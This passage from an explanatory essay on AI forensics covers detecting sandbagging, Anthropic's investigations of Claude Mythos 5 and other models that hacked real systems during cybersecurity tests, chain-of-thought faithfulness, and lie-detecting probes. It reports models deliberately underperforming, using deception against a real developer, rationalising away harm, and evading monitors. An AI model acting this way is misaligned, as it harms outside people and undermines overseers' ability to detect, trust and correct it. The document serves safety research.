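Dyer and colleagues compare two explanations for a series of scores: the agent is following this strategy, or it is incompetent and always takes its weakest action. They calculate the probability of each round's score under each explanation and multiply the results across rounds. The most dangerous action earns 90 points 75% of the time, and the weakest does so 1% of the time. A first score of 90 is therefore 75 times as likely from an agent that began with its most dangerous action as from an incompetent one.

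In simulations with a limit of 500 points, the method distinguished the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points, it became almost useless once the agent could expect 100 rounds of freedom. An agent that has to take its weakest action throughout produces the same scores as one that can do nothing else, so no analysis of those scores can distinguish them.

This is a serious problem because developers will want strict limits for the most dangerous abilities. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom it would gain. They did not test a language model. A real incompetent model would sometimes do moderately well instead of always taking its weakest action. They also accept that an advanced agent might recognise the test and sandbag in a way that evades it.

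### From small models to frontier models

The failure of Cacioli's three models to score below chance is weak evidence about frontier models. The largest had eight billion parameters, and none could reason before answering. A frontier model could write while reasoning that the answer is C and then choose something else. Cacioli cites earlier work in which frontier models, when told to, did badly on dangerous questions while maintaining their general performance. If they did badly by avoiding the right answers, the clinicians' method might work better on them than on small models.

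A more capable model might also avoid failing so badly that its score looks deliberate. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes the experiment in which a model had a reason to keep its score at or below 50%. On a four-choice test, a guesser would score 25%, so a model could score almost twice that and still meet its goal. Like a coached patient, it doesn't need to look completely ignorant. In the auditing game, the models that sandbagged imitated weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods based on their scores. More capable models may also stop bunching their answers on E and F, since that is a crude way to fail.

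Below-chance scores may therefore mainly identify models that are skilled enough to avoid the right answers but not careful enough to hide that they are doing so. A below-chance score on a long test is strong evidence that a model used its knowledge to fail, provided it normally does well on the same questions. An ordinary low score does not show that a model was trying to do well.

### An experiment that would settle it

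Researchers could test how well the clinicians' method works on frontier models by controlling what the models know. They could teach some models a large set of invented facts and leave others untaught, so that the untaught models would have to guess. They would tell some of the taught models to fail. Others would get only a reason to fail, such as a rule against deploying high scorers, and some of these would also read about below-chance scores, as coached patients do.

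All the models would then answer several hundred two-choice questions with the options in random order. Two-choice questions leave the most room to score below chance. On 500 such questions, a guesser would score 45% or less only about once in 70 attempts, so even a mild tendency to avoid the right answers would show. Investigators who didn't know which model was which would try to identify the ones that were failing deliberately.

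If the models that had only a reason to fail scored below chance, evaluators could use the method much as clinicians do. If those models got believable scores instead, evaluators would need other evidence, such as a model's results on the same questions when it has no reason to fail. The experiment should also test untaught models under the same pressure, to find out how often pressure alone makes an honest model's answers look suspicious.

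## Did Claude Mythos 5 know, and could it have stopped?

A test score can sometimes show that a model failed on purpose, but after a harmful act investigators have only a record of what the model did and wrote. In 2026 Anthropic examined one such record twice and came to different conclusions.

Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a configuration error had left the internet open, and Mythos 5 reached it about 30 actions into a session of nearly 1,900. It eventually released harmful software to the public. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Mythos 5 used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

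Early in the session, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. It made a mistake if it believed that, and a misaligned choice if it didn't.

### Anthropic's two readings

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, accepted the model's account. It described this incident and two similar ones as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The prompt had misinformed the models, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target didn't clearly show that they had left the exercise. Mythos 5 also gave two reasons for thinking the sites it visited were staged: it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for them, and they showed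 the year as 2026. Anthropic did think that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading on September 9. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

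The change also affected which model looked worst. In July it seemed to be Claude Opus 4.7, the only one that had recognised its target as real and carried on. In September Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had at least described its situation correctly, while Mythos 5 had kept writing that nothing around it was real, which had counted in its favour in July.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same error. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the Mythos 5 record included the model's written reasoning, and about half of all the actions when that reasoning was removed.

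### What Mythos 5 recognised

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed each result that the model's commands had returned during the session to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement about only three results, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

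Those figures overstate the bias somewhat, partly because the researchers asked the copies whether each result looked real, while nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the session. Leaving out the 27% changes little, because the model still called the results real only about 1.5% of the time when it took a position. More importantly, the copies had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted that assurance would reasonably need more evidence that a result was real.

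We can roughly estimate how much more evidence was needed. Suppose the assurance made a simulation a thousand times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign was twice as likely to appear on the real internet. Ten independent signs would then bring the odds back to about even. But the signs were not independent, since a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. Mythos 5 used this idea to explain everything it saw as part of the simulation. When outside security scanners ran its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

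The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate was around 60% until action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model released the software. Anthropic takes the early peak as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful.

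Acknowledgements rose back to about 40% after the software compacted the session's text a second time. Compaction adds no facts about the outside world, so some of the model's certainty had probably come from its own accumulated reasoning. But acknowledgements had fallen to nearly zero after the first compaction, so clearing away old text did not reliably bring the doubts back.

The answers also depended on who the researchers said would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers described as private notes. It was also slightly less likely to do so just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic calls both effects small. A settled belief shouldn't vary with the audience, but nearly three-quarters of the private notes still acknowledged no harm, which one would not expect from a model that secretly knew the truth.

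When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%, though nothing about the target had changed.

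### Weak signals from inside the model

Anthropic then compared the model's statements with its internal activity, using two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern of activity into a paragraph describing it. A template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a given word.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Activity linked to words like "probably" in sentences calling the surroundings simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text |
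| Actions whose reasoning called the surroundings simulated while the autoencoder's description called them real | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| Answers denying harm that the autoencoder repeatedly described as rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |

All three results suggest hidden doubt, but none is strong evidence. The autoencoder can produce false details, and in four out of five actions its output gave no sign that the model registered its surroundings as real. In the last row, the autoencoder may simply have described the model's text, since a model that writes out an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument.

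Anthropic treats these measurements as inconclusive and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than the reruns or internal measurements, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers. This preference is awkward here because the written reasoning had already misled the company once. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

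### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Criminal law has categories for people who neither knew a fact nor were innocently unaware of it. None of the investigators applies them to Mythos 5, although Anthropic borrows the word "recklessness."

The Model Penal Code, the source of the two-question insanity test, also ranks states of mind. A hunter who shoots at a moving bush and hits a hiker acts knowingly if he is aware that a hiker is there. He acts recklessly if he realises that there might well be one and fires without a good reason to take that risk. If he doesn't think of the possibility but should, he is at most negligent. Recklessness in this sense requires awareness of the risk, whereas Anthropic uses the word for any tendency to press on with a task that could lead to harm, whether or not the model is aware of the risk.

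Wilful blindness is closer to knowledge. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, borrowing the idea from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. In that case, a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, using one bought outside the US that carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the manufacturer as having known about the patent. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

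Mythos 5 doesn't fit that definition well. The highest probability it gave in the exchange about its target was 5%, which is far from high. It never tested systematically whether the internet was real, but failing to check is different from taking steps to avoid finding out, as the manufacturer did by keeping information from its lawyer. The nearest equivalent would be a model that planned a decisive test and then dropped it because of what it might show, and Anthropic reports no such thing.

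The Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. So someone who has sincerely talked himself into a false belief has an answer to the charge that he knew, however bad his reasoning was.

Legal recklessness fits better, at least early on. Around action 80, Mythos 5 wrote that one site's defences seemed like those of the real internet. In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that the planned release would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and then that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. It had noticed the risk and understood what was at stake. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, and weighs the risk against the reason for taking it. Even a small chance of attacking strangers is hard to justify just to finish an exercise.

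By the time of the release, Mythos 5 hardly ever acknowledged the risk. If it sincerely no longer saw the risk, its state of mind then looks more like negligence. But it had argued the risk away while pursuing the same plan, so its state of mind when it committed to the plan is arguably the one to judge.

### Whether stronger evidence would have stopped it

To find out whether the model could have held back, Anthropic reran the session from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers edited the preceding text to make the internet look more obviously real or fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

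At action 67, the model said its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and signs of reality raised that to 88%. But it took the step outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whatever signs it saw. At action 58, it took the step in between 74% and 89% of runs in every condition. In one run it wrote that a site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless."

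Another experiment counts against one possible explanation for this, that Mythos 5 did not care whether its targets were real. The researchers added a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never continued on its original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, which it would have had no reason to do if it did not care about the difference.

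Mythos 5 was therefore able to refrain by the standard of Fischer and Ravizza, who ask only whether some sufficient reason would change the outcome. Mele's house-fire objection has little force here, because nothing suggests that stopping was hard for Mythos 5. It seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop, and disregarding any lesser risk is much closer to recklessness than to a loss of control.

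The results of a second set of reruns look a little like a control problem. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of its own activity after the reminder, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied closely.

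But the model had probably not forgotten the reminder. The intervening turns appear to come from the original session, so they showed Mythos 5 carrying on as if there had been no reminder. A model that reads such a record may infer that the reminder didn't apply, or may simply continue the pattern, as Codex did with buggy code. An experiment where the model writes its own turns after the reminder would show whether the reminder itself loses its effect.

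When Anthropic gave the text up to action 67 to other Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, and most of the rest declined in more than half of the samples. Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. The other models may have found the reasoning easier to reject because they hadn't written it, but their refusals show that a capable model could read the same text and stop.

### How the other models differed

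| Model | What it took its target to be | What stopped it in reruns | What had little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A flat statement that the host was real, or a scope reminder read last | Signs of reality it could explain away |
| Internal research model | A replica, and later a real company | Words in its own reasoning saying the target was real, or permission to quit | Seeing a real company's name |
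| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Notices that it had no permission | Proof that the company was real |

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when the exercise's software shut the target down on schedule. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model itself judged 31% to be real in its reasoning. The model then broke into an outsider's system. Near the end it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

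In July, Anthropic had pointed to that decision as a hopeful sign. When it reran the session from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did so when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, so the real name had some effect, but it rarely made the model stop. If every further ten actions had given the model another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning had kept it going each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

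When the researchers added an instruction saying that the same model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it quit in every run within four turns of losing its target. When they gave it this option after it had deliberated about the internet, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs. Most of its persistence just after losing the target therefore came from having no accepted way to stop.

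A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, shows this more clearly. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so was broken. It later broke into an outsider's system. The broken command doesn't show that the model was unable to avoid the break-in, because it could still have done nothing. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and is less concerned about it.

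Opus 4.7 was instead mistaken about its authorisation. It had come across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When questioned, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it was authorised to enter the system in 75%. Proof that the business had existed for years barely changed its behaviour, with some contact in 67% of reruns instead of 69%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

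In the terms of the M'Naghten rules, Opus 4.7 knew what it was doing but not that the act was wrong. Of the three incidents Anthropic studied closely, this one has the strongest case for being a mistake, but it was a careless mistake. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

### A second incident without the false assurance

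The July interpretation depended on the prompt having misled the models. Another incident that summer tests that excuse. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar exercise in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, it used deception to try to get harmful code into a real developer's project, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

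The system prompt that the institute published for this exercise does not say that the internet was unavailable. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the software-hosting site it was using was probably "genuinely real." It still treated the people on the site as part of the exercise, which a false statement about internet access can't explain. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute's researchers still could not say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

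In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe follow-up reruns they did for the institute. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary that the model would have read after a compaction, for instance that the connection was to the live internet and that an attack would affect real people. A separate program simulated everything the model did next. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

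Mythos 5 showed the same gap between answering and acting that gpt-oss-20b showed in its maze, with much more at stake. Other models showed it too, as six of the seven in that comparison often continued in circumstances where they said that doing so would cause harm. The gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, it was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

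Finally, the researchers added a section to the summary stating that the developers were real and telling the model not to attack them. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs and continued in 3. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement always ended the original attack. Placement may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's statement appeared in the latest result, directly before the model's next move, while the institute's was in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. The institute's runs also gave the model up to 50 turns in which it could continue the attack, and Anthropic's reruns were much shorter.

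### Excuses that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the developer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited as evidence a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it reasoned that a proper exercise would never target a stranger, so the developer could not be one. That assumes attacking the developer was part of the exercise, which is the point in dispute.

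Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the other models tested. It also leaned further towards that conclusion as the attack went on, although an AI grader found that in 18 of the 25 runs the new evidence suggested the developer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by the goal of completing the task.

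The model's one-sided arguments are weaker evidence of a motive than they seem. Many training environments really are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this has taught its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were fake, which they were. A model with this habit would produce one-sided arguments even if it had no motive to finish the task.

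Two results suggest that an urge to succeed, rather than a general habit of suspecting simulations, biased Mythos 5's reasoning. Fresh copies that saw each piece of evidence alone judged most of it real, though a general habit should have affected them too. Anthropic also trained another version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in good conduct, some of which rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible. This version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. If learning to accept failure reduces the bias, the urge to succeed was probably contributing to it. But the extra exercises taught other things as well, which may also explain the lower score.

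### Mistaken, reckless or pretending

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common factor in the summer's incidents at several companies was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring might have prevented the harm whether Mythos 5 was confused or scheming.

The suspicion that Mythos 5 knew all along that the host was real, and only pretended otherwise, rests on the private notes, the contradictory answers and the internal measurements. But if the model already knew, being told so should have made no difference, and the line that told it so stopped the attack. Someone who holds the suspicion could reply that the line removed the model's excuse without teaching it anything, much as a driver who pretends not to have seen the speed limit slows down when a passenger reads the sign aloud.

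Anthropic's later simulations leave the same ambiguity. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In 76% of the harmful runs it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. Either it needs to believe that nobody will get hurt before it does severe harm, or it says so to justify going ahead. The environments were in fact simulations, so it is even harder to fault the model for what it said.

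Mythos 5 may also not have held one consistent belief. Its answers shifted with the question, who it thought was reading, the latest compaction, and whether it was acting or commenting. If so, it is a mistake to ask what it "really" thought. One reader suspected the same about Kimi's cheating.

Most of this disagreement doesn't change the verdict of recklessness. Recklessness requires only that the model registered a real risk to others and went ahead without a good reason, and its own words around action 80 show that it did. Whether its later certainty was sincere affects how much worse than reckless it was. There is stronger evidence that it could have stopped than that it knew, because simple additions to the text did stop it.

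An outside investigation might narrow the possibilities, particularly since Anthropic was examining its own model. The company has agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI is also sharing its own transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR appears not to have published findings on these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a related subject but is based solely on the company's August risk report.

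### Tests that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would give Mythos 5 a quick and trustworthy way to check whether a host is real. In half of the runs, a "real" result would end the exercise. In the other half, it would give the model a new target to continue with. An honestly mistaken model should use the check about equally often in both, and stop attacking a host that turned out to be real. An indifferent model would rarely use it. A wilfully blind model would avoid it mainly when the answer could end its task, which is the kind of deliberate step the Supreme Court required. A model that secretly knew the answer might avoid the check in the same way, but the law treats wilful blindness as knowledge.

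Another experiment would reverse the model's incentive by keeping the recorded evidence but changing the task so that Mythos 5 could complete it only if the host were real. If the model then concluded from the same evidence that the host was real, it had earlier called the host a simulation because that suited the task. If it still called the host a simulation, training had probably given it a habit of doing so.

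Researchers could test how much Mythos 5's beliefs affected its behavior by using the kind of invented documents that Haroen and colleagues used to change what models believed about monitoring. They could train one copy of Mythos 5 to expect that security exercises sometimes spill onto the real internet, and another to expect that they never do. If the first copy attacked much less often, the original model's false belief helped cause its attacks. If both attacked equally often, and the first did so while saying that its targets were probably real, ignorance would be a poor excuse for what Mythos 5 did.

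## What self-reports and internal measurements can prove

In July 2026 Anthropic accepted what Mythos 5 had written about its own beliefs, and in September the company said it should not have. Forensic psychiatrists have a similar problem with defendants' self-reports. A defendant who pleads insanity has a reason to lie, and by the time a psychiatrist meets him, he may have been medicated for months and heard a lawyer explain the legal test.

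### Checking a defendant's story

AAPL advises examiners to ask the defendant what he did, thought and felt before, during and after the crime, and then to compare his answers with what victims, witnesses and police officers report. If the accounts conflict, the examiner can ask him why. Examiners should read original records instead of summaries where they can. Useful records include text messages, diaries and recorded phone calls from jail. If a man says that psychosis left him unable to manage his money, bank records of complicated transactions are evidence against his claim. A defendant's claim that voices drove him to attack someone is more credible if old medical records show that doctors saw him react to voices in the same way before the crime.

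Defendants' accounts of their symptoms can also be wrong in both directions. Those who plead insanity may be more likely than ordinary patients to invent symptoms, but AAPL warns that people with paranoia may hide real ones, so a defendant who says he is well may still be ill.

To tell feigned psychosis from real psychosis, clinicians look for details that people inventing an illness tend to get wrong. Hallucinated voices usually come and go, and many patients have found ways to cope with them, such as listening to music. Fakers more often describe voices that never stop or commands that nobody could disobey. Real delusions usually develop gradually and change how a person lives, so family and colleagues tend to notice, whereas an invented delusion may appear only after an arrest. Claiming to hear voices is also easier than keeping up disjointed speech and flat emotion through hours of interviews.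 Some structured interviews include questions about symptoms that sound mad but that real patients hardly ever report, and a person who claims many of them is probably faking.

No single sign is conclusive, because some real patients have unusual symptoms and others exaggerate an illness they do have. The signs also concern whether the illness is genuine now, and AAPL says that psychological tests cannot show someone's state of mind at the time of the offence. A man who fakes symptoms in jail may still have been psychotic when he committed the crime.

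### The chain of thought as testimony

A model's chain of thought has an advantage over a defendant's interview because the model writes it before or during the act. But it may be incomplete, as the earlier experiments with hints suggested.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. In a similar 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates for Young's models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's was 74.8%, perhaps higher than in 2025 because Young's hints were more explicit. The models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it said they had given the same answer before,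 and most often (79.4%) when it referred to an answer key that someone had obtained without permission.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are counted. Two automated methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same texts. Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since almost any change to a question can alter the answer of a model that is unsure.

Investigators who can see only the final answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

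What a model leaves out of its reasoning seems to depend on how it was influenced. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday tasks such as choosing a flight. In one version, the user mentioned in passing that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. In the other, the user told the model to act on this criticism and hide that it had done so. A second AI model, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning.

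When the user had ordered concealment, this monitor caught 60–94% of the changed decisions, because the order tended to show up in the reasoning. After a casual remark, its detection rate was 41–46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. In the flight-style choices, adding instructions that a developer might use to reduce bias lowered detection from 16% to 5%, although the remark still influenced the models. A secret plan is therefore more likely to leave a written trace than a bias the model never considers.

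Models are also less able to hide reasoning that they need to write down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared hints that stated an answer with hints that the model had to work out, for instance by arithmetic. All eleven models followed some of the simple hints, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. When the hint required a calculation, this rate fell to near the no-hint level for most models.

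This result might help distinguish incapacity from unwillingness, but Dhoot and colleagues can't tell which one explains it. The models may have been unable to work out the harder hints, or less willing to follow them once they had to reason openly. Models also differ in how much they can work out without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply large numbers almost as well without writing anything down, so such a calculation wouldn't force it to reveal much.

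Training can change how openly a model explains its answers. Dhoot and colleagues followed OLMo-3 through its training. After the stage that used worked examples, it often found the right answer, noticed that the hint pointed to a different one, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on people's preferences between answers, it followed fewer hints. When it did follow one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present the conclusion as its own. The earlier version misbehaved more often, but an investigator would detect its misbehavior more easily.

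### Why investigators still read it

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's reasoning reflects what caused an act (faithfulness) from whether a reader can use it to catch misconduct (monitorability). Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An incomplete account can still help catch misconduct, as when a burglar's diary leaves out his motives but records where he was on the night of the burglary. To find out why a model acted, an investigator needs faithful reasoning, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that even the most advanced public models still write unfaithful reasoning, though developers' internal tests show improvement.

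*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) advises researchers not to accept the chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. Model forensics researchers already test the hypotheses they draw from it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with models that blackmailed people in simulations. Some models wrote about preserving themselves, which looked like a confession of motive. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the researchers regenerated the reasoning from those sentences onward and found that the sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed people.

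The same post points out that a perfect lie detector would not replace readable reasoning, because investigators who could get a true answer to any yes-or-no question about a model would still need to know what to ask. Few people, for example, would have thought to ask DeepSeek R1 whether it was being loyal to an earlier copy of itself.

### Asking the model about itself

Models sometimes answer direct questions about themselves accurately. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong trivia answers. These models rated themselves as more harmful after the fine-tuning, and as less harmful after further training made them safer. A post on the work, *misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, gives correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the models' measured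 behavior and their self-reports. The researchers can't say whether the models were observing themselves or had adopted a harmful character that describes itself as harmful.

Other models claim to have hidden goals or training that they don't have. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, questioned Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with no hidden goal. It said that it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective." They also questioned Oak, the model in the auditing game that held back only on hacking challenges. Oak correctly said yes when asked whether it had been trained to do this. But Cedar, which held back on other tests, and the ordinary Llama model gave the same answer, so Oak's answer was no evidence of how it had been trained.

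### Lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. This makes lie detectors hard to test. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also have come to believe the claim, or be repeating it without any belief either way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the truth they were supposed to be hiding.

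They therefore ran two tests. In the first, they told 31 models of very different sizes either to lie or to be honest about trivia, using only questions each model normally got right. In the second, they used 13 models they had trained to keep a secret. Some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately failed maths questions in English and denied doing so.

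To check that the models hadn't just memorised a denial, the researchers asked questions whose answers depended indirectly on the secret. For example, a model that takes the user to be a woman should use feminine endings when it translates her sentence about herself into French. The better of the two base models acted on its supposed belief in 78% of such cases. Clinicians similarly look at what a patient does when he isn't thinking about the examination.

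The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe that reads the model's activity as it answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
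| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were following an instruction to lie. But two of them were almost useless on models trained to lie, which are closer to the case evaluators fear.

A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning stated the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this is partly circular. To prove that a model is lying, they must first detect the lie another way, so their tests can't include lies that nobody knows how to detect.

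Probes can also raise false alarms. An earlier study reported that a probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2%. If one statement in a thousand is a lie, then among 100,000 statements the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest statements, so about 7% of its alarms would be right. A much larger share would be right after a harmful act, when there is already reason to suspect a lie. But the 1% figure comes from everyday requests, and an honest model questioned about an incident may set off the alarm more often.

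Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could be useful alongside other evidence, but they do not think current detectors can support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal."

### What a probe has to be compared with

While a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect these lists from two sets of examples, such as lies and honest answers. They then look for weights that separate the two sets. In the usual version, the probe's estimate that a new example belongs to the first set is

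P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *w·h* is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. This is the same curve as in item response theory, so a total of 2 again gives 88%.

A high estimate shows only that the new example resembles the first set in some way that distinguished the two sets. For example, if researchers compared liars in a police station with honest people at home, their test might detect whether someone is in a police station rather than whether they are lying.

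Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained a probe that learned to recognise fine-tuning instead of sandbagging. They trained it to distinguish a model fine-tuned to sandbag from the original model, which it did perfectly. But it also flagged as sandbagging 99.0% and 99.5% of examples from two models that they had fine-tuned harmlessly. A developer who relied on the probe would have accused almost any fine-tuned model of sandbagging.

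Researchers therefore have to test a probe for sandbagging on honest models with a similar training history. Soopal and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang, who argued in 2019 that a probe is informative only if it beats a control that keeps everything except the property in question. Even a probe that passes this test may detect information that the model never uses, as the classifier for dangerous medical cases may have done.

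Investigators should also compare internal evidence with what they could have learned by reading the transcript. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models and changed the prompts to find out what affected it. In one case, a model made a coding error because the names of two inputs were misleading. The researchers then gave an AI agent each transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, including the kind Anthropic used on Mythos 5, but none of the tools improved the predictions.

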